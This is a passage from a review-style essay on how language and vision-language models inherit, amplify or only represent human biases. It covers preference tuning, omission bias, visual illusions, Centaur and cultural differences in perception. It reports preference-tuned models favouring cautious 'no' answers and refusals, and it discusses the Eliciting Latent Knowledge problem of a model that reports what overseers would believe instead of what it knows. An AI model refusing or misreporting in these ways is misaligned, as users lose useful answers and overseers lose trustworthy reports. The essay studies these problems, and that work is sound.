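Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their comparison supports this, but a score of 0.104 indicates weak grouping on a scale that runs to 1. Models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same tuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't show that human text caused the difference. The researchers tuned only a limited set of added weights, which may understate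 the effect of full tuning, though the same pattern appeared in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

This result is compatible with the 2023 study. The base OLMo scored near zero on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments. After its original tuning, these scores fell to −0.13 and −0.32, the reverse of the human bias, while T5's rose to 0.17 and 0.50. Most copies kept the direction typical of their base model, even when tuned on the other model's data. So tuning made these biases appear, but the base model largely determined their direction.

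### Stronger than people, and different from them

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 participants from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). Omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have better results, was stronger in the models than in the participants.

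A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. It replicated the omission bias and found that most models, unlike people, also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A third study found both biases in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. There, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the models.

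To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The biases therefore apparently came from training on what a company and its users considered good chatbot behavior, not from tuning in general. The preference for "no" may come from human judgments even if people don't make this mistake themselves, since raters might simply like cautious answers from a chatbot.

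### From a moderate preference to a near-constant answer

Preference tuning can exaggerate what raters like. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer A to a bolder answer B. A reward model usually converts such choices into scores r by assuming that

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A 60% preference then gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning seeks high scores but penalizes departures from the base model, with a strength β. The best solution is

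odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the base model was evenly split, the odds after tuning are 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Probability of the cautious answer after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, it almost always gives the cautious answer, although four in ten raters preferred the other one.

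This mechanism requires a majority among the raters, not in people's own behavior. In dilemmas that pit self-interest against the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, so their own choices contained no majority to exaggerate. Yet the models chose that option 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, and about half the time when it required action, 404 Media reports.

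Two separate leanings could explain the models' numbers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes how the form of a question affects an answer with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's view of the issue, m is the pull of the question's form, and s is small if the model switches abruptly between answers. Let θ stand for a leaning toward altruism and m for a leaning toward inaction. If θ/s and m/s are both 2.44, they cancel out when altruism requires action, which gives 50%. When altruism means doing nothing, they add up and give 99.25%. Either leaning alone would give 92%. The published figures are averages over models and dilemmas, so this shows only that two strong but not absolute preferences can combine into a nearly fixed answer.

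### Preferring a word, a position or a verdict

A model may often answer "no" because it tends to reject proposals, because it favors the word itself, or because of where the word appears in the prompt. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias toward "no" even where "no" expressed agreement. Replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no options in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

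To separate the possible causes, Huang asked ten recent models whether they approve or oppose, printed "yes" first or last, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total leaning of −0.91, toward "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, and with neutral labels the model showed almost no preference for rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a total of only −0.08 and would have passed an audit that only reverses the question, but it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42 once words and positions were balanced.

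The same ambiguity affects measurements of omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend can put an injured deer out of its misery. The first version asks whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both means choosing inaction both times, although the deer is left alive in the first version and killed in the second. The models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs. But inaction always required the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would also look biased toward omission.

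A model choosing at random answers "no" to both versions 25% of the time and "yes" to both 25% of the time, so the difference between these two rates indicates a leaning better than the first rate alone. Gemma-3-12B leaned clearly toward "no", answering "no" twice in 55% of pairs and "yes" twice in 1%. The figures were 6% and 9% for GPT-4o, and 6% and 23% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which leaned toward action.

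Within model families, the larger version had less omission bias. The rate fell from 49% to 11% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and from 55% to 30% between two sizes of Gemma. Asking eight of the models to reason step by step lowered their average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised the share of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these models had more omission bias than people.

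### Passing the explicit test

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did well on standard tests of social bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between people from different groups, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

The researchers then used an indirect test modeled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. They asked models to pick one of two group names for each word in a list. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. The exceptions were associations with Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the bias favored gay people.

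A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Such decisions were biased on average, but less strongly than the word associations. Models refused to answer in about 20% of decision tests but never in the word test.

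Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's associations are more extreme than people's. That is hard to establish, because the human test measures reaction times and the model test counts words. A model also writes its whole list in one response, so its first few pairings may set a pattern for the rest. The model's decisions are better evidence of a practical problem, since assigning workshops by gender affects people regardless of the cause.

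### Does alignment hide and amplify bias?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that alignment training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but doesn't remove the biased associations that drive their decisions. For example, models that describe African Americans positively when asked directly were more likely to assign low-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to people who said the same things in Standard American English. The models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English and sentence them to death. The paper also argues that models exaggerate human biases and that many biases grow with each generation.

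The gap between stated and indirect bias is well supported, but its cause is less certain. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had already been preference-tuned, so the experiment shows that biased associations survive tuning, but not whether tuning changed their strength. The best evidence that tuning strengthens biases comes from comparisons with base models, which concern gambles, logic and moral dilemmas rather than race or gender.

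The claim about successive generations has clear exceptions. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.20 on the certainty effect, down from its predecessor's 0.43, and it also scored slightly lower on belief bias. But the decoy effect for expensive targets rose from 0.00 to 0.38. Larger models showed stronger word associations in Bai and colleagues' tests, but their decisions were not more biased. Huang found that neither size nor release date predicted how strongly a question's form affected the answer. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects with maximum reasoning and several clear ones without it. Judgments of faces did become more biased in newer models. The trend therefore depends on which bias is measured and on how the user runs the model.

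### Forecasting errors before and after ChatGPT

Forecasting questions eventually have a correct answer, so we can use them to compare the errors of models and people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Spiro averaged the errors within five subject areas and compared the models with the people on the site.

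For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the bias patterns of people and models correlated at 0.87. Both overestimated the probability of technological events most, by about 0.25. People could not have copied these biases from ChatGPT, and Spiro infers that the models inherited them from human-written training data.

The inference is weak, as Spiro partly acknowledges by calling the analysis suggestive. The correlation is based on only five points, one for each subject area (p = 0.053), and it falls to about 0.55 without technology, which is based on 16 questions. For questions resolved later, the correlation was −0.28, although the change was not statistically significant. Models and people are also scored against the same outcomes. If several widely expected inventions did not appear, both would have large errors on technology without either having learned from the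 other.

For the same reason, Spiro's finding that the three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average doesn't by itself show a shared bias. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcomes vary.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also warn that people adopt the biases of the models they use, and that these biases then return in new training data. Spiro looked for such an effect on human forecasts in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but the shift was not significant after Spiro accounted for movement toward the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so a modest influence remains possible.

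### Biases that the training data do not explain

Some human-like errors have no clear origin. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in random series of numbers. The models gave an acceptable answer, such as that the series was random, in 0% to 52% of cases, and those with built-in reasoning did better. People also see patterns in noise, but the request implied that a pattern existed, so a model tuned to follow instructions may have invented one to comply.

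*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites a 2025 study by Wu, Liu and colleagues in which language models developed preferences among invented social groups while selecting candidates. This is a cleaner test because no existing prejudice could apply to the groups and the researchers controlled the candidates' actual quality.

The study's title attributes the biases to "adaptive exploration", which could work as follows. Suppose candidates from two groups each succeed 80% of the time, and an employer tries one from each, then always hires from the group with the better success rate. There is a 32% chance that one of the first two succeeds and the other fails. The employer then never returns to the group whose candidate failed, because its success rate stays at zero while the other group's stays above zero. This bias can arise without any human prejudice about the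 groups, although a model could still have learned from human text to generalize from so little experience.

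## Representing human biases without sharing them

A network can represent a human error, and even predict it precisely, without making it, just as an optician can know which letters a patient is likely to confuse and still read the chart correctly. It is hard to establish whether a network does this, because its correct answer about a well-known error may come from memory.

### Two equal lines

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line whose fins open outward looks longer than an equally long line that ends in arrowheads. As in the earlier example of line lengths, people's average report h is the true length s plus a shared error b, which here depends on the fins:

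h = s + b

Suppose both lines are 100 mm long, and b is +5 mm for the top line and −5 mm for the bottom one. A system that represents s and b separately can use them for different tasks:

| Task | What to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say which line is longer | s | Neither (100 mm and 100 mm) |
| Predict which line people will call longer | s + b | The top one (105 mm and 95 mm) |
| Work out the top line's length from a report of 105 mm | h − b | 100 mm |
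| Cut a rod to match the top line | s | 100 mm |

The system is correct to predict that people will call the top line longer. It shares their bias only if it uses the perceived length, s + b, in a task that calls for the actual length, s, for example by cutting a rod to 105 mm.

A single report also contains noise, so a system that receives one should work with probabilities. If h now stands for that report and c for the fins, Bayes' rule gives

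p(s | h, c) ∝ p(h | s, c) · p(s)

The term p(h | s, c) models how people misreport length. It predicts their error when the true length is known and helps correct it when only their report is known.

A network can represent the truth and still share a human bias. Qwen2.5-VL-32B retained accurate information about the angle in the Watanabe illusion but still gave the human-like answer. The definition therefore depends on which quantity the system uses for its answer or action.

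### Measuring, seeing and recalling

Vision-language models make a good test case because researchers can measure the true lengths and ask about them in words. But famous illusions appear online with explanations, so a model can answer from memory. Three kinds of system would answer "Which line is longer?" as follows:

| How the system answers | Equal lines, fins favor the top | Bottom line clearly longer, fins favor the top | Equal lines, no fins |
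|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the lines | Same | Bottom | Same |
| Sees them as people do | Top | Bottom | Same |
| Recalls that the lines in this famous picture are equal | Same | Same | Depends on what it recalls |

The standard picture can't distinguish measuring from recalling. That takes a picture with a real difference.

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, the 2023 study in which larger models tended to answer more like people, addressed the more basic problem that a model may be unable to compare two objects at all. It paired each illusion with a plain picture that had no distorting context. An answer counted as human-like only if the model called the objects the same in the plain picture and different in the illusion. About half of the answers were unusable, mostly because the model failed on the plain picture.

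Among the usable answers, the smallest Unified-IO model gave 33 that were human-like and 221 that matched the physical facts, while the largest gave 142 human-like answers and 34 that matched the facts. But LLaVA's human-like answers fell from 13 to 6 as model size increased, and the reported correlations are based on only four sizes per family. The two objects were physically identical in every scored picture, so a human-like answer could have come from the illusion affecting how the model processed the image or from descriptions of the illusion in its training data.

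Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten illusions to remove the effect, for example by giving the Müller-Lyer lines very different lengths or replacing the ambiguous duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized most of the original illusions, but they also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions.

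People who fall for the Müller-Lyer illusion still notice when one line is much longer, so these mistakes are not human-like. They suggest that the models matched each picture to a familiar one. The test used only one altered picture per illusion, and the models also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures.

Ullman's questions did not specify whether a model should describe the picture as it is or as it looks. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked about each separately in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They used 28 genuine illusions and 28 fake ones, in which the difference that people see is real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the genuine illusions, or 75%, compared with 62.5% for people. On this evidence alone, GPT-4o seems to represent both what is in the picture and how people misperceive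 it.

Results on the fake illusions contradict this. On the fakes that corresponded to those 21 pictures, GPT-4o got both answers right only 3 times. In 17 cases it correctly described how the picture looked but got the physical fact wrong, typically by saying that two circles of different sizes were the same. Claude 3.5 made the same kind of mistake on 16 of 17 fakes. The most common human answer was correct for every fake.

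Recall does not explain all of these errors. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding patterns from the fakes, GPT-4o's rate of fully correct answers rose from 14% to 52%, so the patterns had misled it. Claude 3.5's rate rose only from 0% to 12%, so it seems to have missed the size differences even when nothing in the picture suggested an illusion.

### What later models do

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 15 models and 27 illusions. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question such as "Are they the same?" and its opposite. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on classic illusions but 4.5% on versions with a real difference. Without the illusion pattern, its score fell less, from 96.6% to 52.2%. This suggests that the familiar pattern made GPT-5 ignore differences it could otherwise detect.

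The illusion pattern lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy by about 21 percentage points whether or not there was a real difference, so its failure to notice changes doesn't need a separate explanation based on memory.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points on the changed pictures and fell by 84 on the originals. They interpret this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. But a model that merely changed its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce the same pattern, because "same" is correct for the originals and wrong for the changed pictures.

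*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes a different remedy, editing the picture before the model receives it. Weakening the surrounding pattern removes both the illusion and the cue for the model to recall it. The edits are specific to each type of illusion, so designers have to know in advance which pattern causes the error.

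The most recent evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers. Each illusion also had a reversed version and a control without the elements that cause the effect. For comparisons between two sides, Watanabe measured

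D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

where n_ill is the number of answers naming the side that looks larger, longer or lighter to people, and n_other is the number naming the other side. A model that always says "top" gets 0.5, because the illusion favors the top in one version and the bottom in the other.

Sonnet with extended reasoning gave the illusory answer 0.6% of the time when asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent question for other illusions. It gave the illusory answer 87% of the time when told the truth and asked how the picture looked. D was 0.85 on the two-sided illusions, so the answers followed the drawing. They still followed it when the prompt falsely stated that the opposite side was larger, although Sonnet usually repeated the false claim on control pictures.

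This is close to the separation in the two-line example, but the models still relied partly on recall. For the Kanizsa triangle and several other figures, they gave the illusory answer to 90–100% of the control pictures. They could also have answered "same" from memory to the physical question about every illusion, because Watanabe put real 10% differences only in pictures without the distorting elements. Sonnet detected 99–100% of those differences and might well detect them in pictures with the distorting elements too, but the experiment didn't test this.

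Watanabe also cautions that the models may have learned how people describe such figures instead of seeing them in a human-like way. For example, a model could apply the rule that outward fins make a line look longer. This possibility matters for theories of machine vision, but it doesn't affect the distinction between representing a bias and sharing it, because a model that uses the rule only to predict how lines look to people represents the human bias without being subject to it.

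### Training one model to give both answers

Training can directly teach a model to separate what people perceive from what is physically there. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, generated 19,000 pictures, half of them with illusions that they confirmed with human participants. They trained one copy of LLaVA-1.5 to give the physical answer when a question asked for a judgment "based on pixel values" and the answer people reported when it asked for one "based on human perception".

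The table shows how often the model gave the requested kind of answer before and after this training.

| Illusion | Physical answer when asked about pixels | Human answer when asked about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness changes how dark a patch looks | 35% → 84% | 37% → 79% |
| Dark stripes change how a color looks | 30% → 85% | 40% → 77% |
| An object looks red through a filter though no pixel is red | 20% → 68% | 65% → 82% |

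Before training, the wording of the question made little difference to the network's answers. After training, the same network gave different answers about the same picture depending on whether it was asked for the human judgment or the physical answer. Training on human judgments didn't introduce their error into the network's physical answers, because the data labeled them as human judgments and supplied the physical answer separately. Similarity datasets such as THINGS contain only the human judgment.

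### Models built to predict people

Some models are fine-tuned only to predict human behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each example describes an experiment in words and lists what one participant did. The training loss is computed only on the participant's responses.

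The researchers tested Centaur on people it had not been trained on. They scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for specific tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64% (e^(−0.44)), 56% and 57%, respectively.

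After learning to predict human mistakes, Centaur still did about as well as Llama on ordinary performance tests, and better on some. But its results on tests of human-likeness moved closer to people's, which is not surprising because the model has no separate output for its own best answer. As with the models of first impressions, the errors are useful for predicting people but harmful when someone takes the output as advice.

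Critics question whether Centaur models the mental process behind these choices at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. Such patterns can be powerful. Suppose that people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A predictor that knows only this, and nothing about the task, scores

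−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

This would beat the 0.56 that the psychologists' models averaged, although it explains nothing about why people choose as they do.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing or replacing parts of the text. It still predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with a false instruction to always answer "J". When only the sequence of choices remained, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

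The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript still showed that participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor should predict that the participant will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also performed best with the original text in every task, so it used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, says that the test covers too few tasks to refute the approach but shifts the burden of proof.

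In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on 14 smaller models trained on the same data. They kept each person's choices but replaced the details of what the person saw and what happened next with placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. Choice history alone therefore can't explain their performance. But a predictor that only lacks information can still guess at chance level, so the unfamiliar format probably caused part of the drop.

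The same models were much less reliable on new experiments. On Psych-101, all 14 had predicted people's behavior better than the best model without this training, but only 3 did so on 18 experiments outside it. This limits their use for correcting human errors, because a good fit to familiar experiments doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for new ones. To correct the line judgments, for example, a system has to predict how b changes when the fins change, including for figures that nobody has tested.

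A model can also predict people's choices without reproducing the process that leads to them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli (2025) describes Centaur in *Not Even Wrong* as a step toward a model of "behavior sans cognition".

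### Expecting people to be rational

Language models without such training can err in the other direction. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The models' predictions were closer than people's choices to expected value theory, which multiplies each prize by its probability. For example, the theory predicts that people will prefer an 80% chance of $4,000 to a certain $3,000, but many take the $3,000 because of the certainty effect.

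People make a similar mistake about one another. When the researchers asked models to infer what someone wanted from that person's choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with those of human participants, who also tended to assume that others choose rationally. The models thus seem to share people's biased theory of human behavior.

Models without behavioral training can also differ from people without being more rational. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 simulate 929 participants in a security game. Attackers in the game estimate where a defender has placed new protection and then choose a target. GPT-4.1 produced only 19 different sets of estimates, compared with 340 from real participants, and nearly always attacked the target it rated most likely to be protected. Training on a small sample of human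 answers greatly reduced both problems, but no version of the model reproduced the statistical relationships in the original study.

### Learning what people want from flawed choices

A system that assumes people choose rationally will treat their mistakes as preferences. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict people's decisions from what they want, from inverse models, which infer what people want from their decisions. An inverse model works by reversing a forward model, so its accuracy is limited by the forward model's accuracy.

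Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built known biases into the forward model. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of value u that is d minutes away currently feels worth

u / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. In a simplified version of their setting, someone values a salad at 10 and a donut at 6, with k = 1. The salad café is 6 minutes away, and a donut shop lies on the route, 4 minutes from the start. Another donut shop is 3.5 minutes away in the other direction.

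| | Salad café | Donut shop on the route | Other donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Value at the door of the donut shop on the route | 3.33 | 6.00 | Lower than 6.00 |

The person sets out for the salad but buys a donut. A system that uses only the purchase infers that this person prefers donuts, but someone who wanted a donut from the start would have gone to the nearer shop. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting can explain the whole route and infer that the person values the salad more. Evans and colleagues found that human observers also explained such choices as systematic departures from rationality.

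This method works only if researchers already know the form of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens if they don't. Let R be a person's preferences and let a planner P be the process that turns preferences into behavior π:

π = P(R)

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of P and R produce it. Someone who always buys donuts could be a rational person who likes them, a person who dislikes them and always chooses the worst option, or a person with no preference who buys them from habit. These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so more observations can't show which one is correct.

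Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Adding little more than two minus signs, one to the preferences and one to the planner, turns a rational donut lover into an irrational donut hater who behaves the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such implausible explanations are about as simple as the simplest ones that fit the behavior. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include the many ways people err.

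As with the lines, the observer sees only the combined effect. A ruler can measure the lengths, but no comparable instrument can measure preferences, so researchers have to add assumptions, such as that people are more likely to choose well when they have time to think. The result matters less if these assumptions are reasonable, but behavior alone cannot confirm them.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two such assumptions in small simulated worlds. In one, the system knew what the simulated person wanted in some tasks, used those known preferences to learn the person's planner, and then applied the planner to other tasks. In the other, the system began with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

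Learning the planner could give more accurate estimates of people's preferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated the planner, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. The researchers therefore favor combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Better networks may reduce the approximation error, but they would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

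### Training rewards the expected answer

A network that represents both the truth and the human error still has to learn which one to report. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and agree on the wrong answer to 50 of them. A network that reports the truth matches 950 labels, while one that reports what the labelers believe matches all 1,000. Training on these labels therefore favors reporting what the labelers believe, and the advantage is larger for a network that can predict people's errors more accurately.

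*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The system may represent the theft, but a person who sees only the picture would say the diamond is safe. The researchers contrast a "direct translator", which reports what the system represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what the person would conclude.

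Discarding the 50 mistaken labels would not fully solve the problem, because both policies would match the remaining 950 and the network could learn either one. Which it learns may depend on which is easier. In a separate experiment by Mao and colleagues, training only on physical answers raised the share of physical answers to more than 90% for two kinds of color illusion, while training only on human answers had a weaker effect. Simulating people was apparently harder than reporting the pixels. Reporting the pixels may not stay easier, since in both model families that they compared by size, larger models gave more human-like answers even when asked about pixel values.

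Asking what is "actually" true helps if the network has learned to connect that word with the facts. Mao and colleagues could teach this connection because they had the pixel values, and Sonnet 5.5 could have learned it from the many explanations of famous illusions. For an error that nobody has noticed, people give the same answer whether someone asks what is true or what most people believe, so their answers would not teach a network that the two questions differ.

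## Which people: differences between cultures and individuals

Comparisons of networks with "people" tend to hide differences between cultures and individuals. Because there is no single human representation, researchers choose which one a network should copy when they decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

### An average that matches nobody

In the earlier line example, each estimate consisted of the true length t, a shared error d and individual noise. Some of that noise is not random, because people differ from one another in lasting ways. If person i belongs to group g and answers on several occasions, numbered k, an estimate is

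y = t + d + c_g + aᵢ + uᵢₖ

Here d is the error common to all groups and c_g is group g's departure from it. The term aᵢ is person i's lasting departure from the group, and uᵢₖ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. If each group makes up a share π_g of a large pool, the average estimate approaches

t + d + Σ π_g c_g

The error that a pool of people appears to share depends on who is in the pool. For example, group A might see a 100 mm line in an illusion as 120 mm, while group B sees it correctly.

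| Share of group A in the pool | Pooled average (mm) | Distance from A's view (mm) | Distance from B's view (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 118 | 2 | 18 |
| 100% | 120 | 0 | 20 |

A network trained on the equal pool outputs 110 mm, a length that neither group sees. Adding more judges in the same proportions doesn't change that output.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion across cultures

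The most famous evidence for such group differences comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 samples, including 208 residents of Evanston, Illinois, 100 Zulu and 46 San hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Each person saw 12 drawings with lines of different real lengths and said which line was longer. Each person's score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. The Americans scored high, while the San and some other groups showed almost no effect.

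Segall and colleagues attributed the difference to carpentry. People who live among right-angled corners may learn to interpret outward fins as the far corner of a room and arrowheads as the near edge of a building, so their visual system enlarges the line that seems farther away. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues made this study a leading example in their argument that psychology relies too heavily on "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) participants. They called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

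Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. Guppies, pigeons and horses respond to the illusion, and the statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce it. It also occurs with dots instead of lines, and by touch. In one experiment with raised ridges, one line had to be 30% longer than the other to feel equal, compared with 28% by sight.

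Their most striking evidence comes from nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, whom surgeons had treated for cataracts present from birth. When the children took off their eye patches two days later, all nine showed the illusion on every version of the figure. Henrich and colleagues have objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's earlier vision uncertain. The sample size matters little, since nine children who were guessing would have only a 1 in 512 chance of all choosing the illusory line. The crude measure is a more serious problem, because it can't show whether the illusion was as strong in these children as in others.

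Amir and Firestone also found problems in the original data:

- Only the Zulu and San samples lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average.
- Laborers at a South African gold mine were among the least susceptible, although they worked among rails and other straight structures.
- Segall and colleagues excluded people who chose the illusory line every time, on the assumption that they had misunderstood the task. This removes the most susceptible people along with the confused ones. With everyone included, the Zulu came closer to the Western samples.
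- Other studies found the opposite pattern. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported the strongest illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India, ahead of the English.

This is a convincing case against the claim that carpentry creates the illusion, but some evidence suggests that upbringing changes the illusion's strength. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* tested children on four figures, including the Müller-Lyer. The average distortion was 20.1% in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* studied the Ebbinghaus illusion in 336 people. British children showed it from the age of 7 or 8, but children in remote villages of the Himba, a people of northern Namibia, showed none until 9 or 10. The illusion remained stronger among the British in adulthood, and it was stronger in Namibian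 children who grew up in a nearby town than in the village children.

Caparos and Boissin (2024) raise the possibility that general cognitive ability, rather than the visual environment, explains why town dwellers show a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion than villagers. Bressan and Kramer (2021), in *Most Findings Obtained With Untimed Visual Illusions Are Confounded*, found that some illusions change in strength the longer people look. A group that takes longer to answer may therefore seem to perceive an illusion differently only because it looked for longer.

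Comparisons between industrialized countries have found less difference. A study of people in the United States and China found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, although the Chinese participants said more about the backgrounds of pictures, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. *When stripes in clothes deceive* found that horizontal stripes make a dress look narrower to people in both an Eastern and a Western culture.

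### Circles or rectangles

Larger differences appear when a picture can be seen in two ways. The Coffer illusion is a black-and-white pattern in which people can find both rectangles and circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw rectangles first or exclusively, while 96% of Himba villagers saw circles first or exclusively. The table gives detailed figures, including those for Namibians living in a town, from blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025).

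| | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 81% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Namibian town | Not reported | 13% | 67% | 19% |
| Himba villages | Under 2% | Under 3% | 48% | 48% |

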